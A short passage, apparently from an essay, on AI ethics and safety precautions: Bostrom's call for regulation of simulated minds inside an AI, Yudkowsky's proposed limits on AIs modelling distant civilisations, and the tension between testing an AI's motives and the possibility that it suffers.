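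Bostrom has also called for protective regulation, because an AI could create such beings in its own mind, where nobody would see them. Yudkowsky has proposed that AIs shouldn't be allowed to think about distant civilisations in detail until people have extremely strong assurance that they are safe. Some of these precautions conflict with checking what an evolved mind wants. Engineers learn more about its motives by testing it in more situations, including frightening ones, but this may also do more harm if it can suffer.
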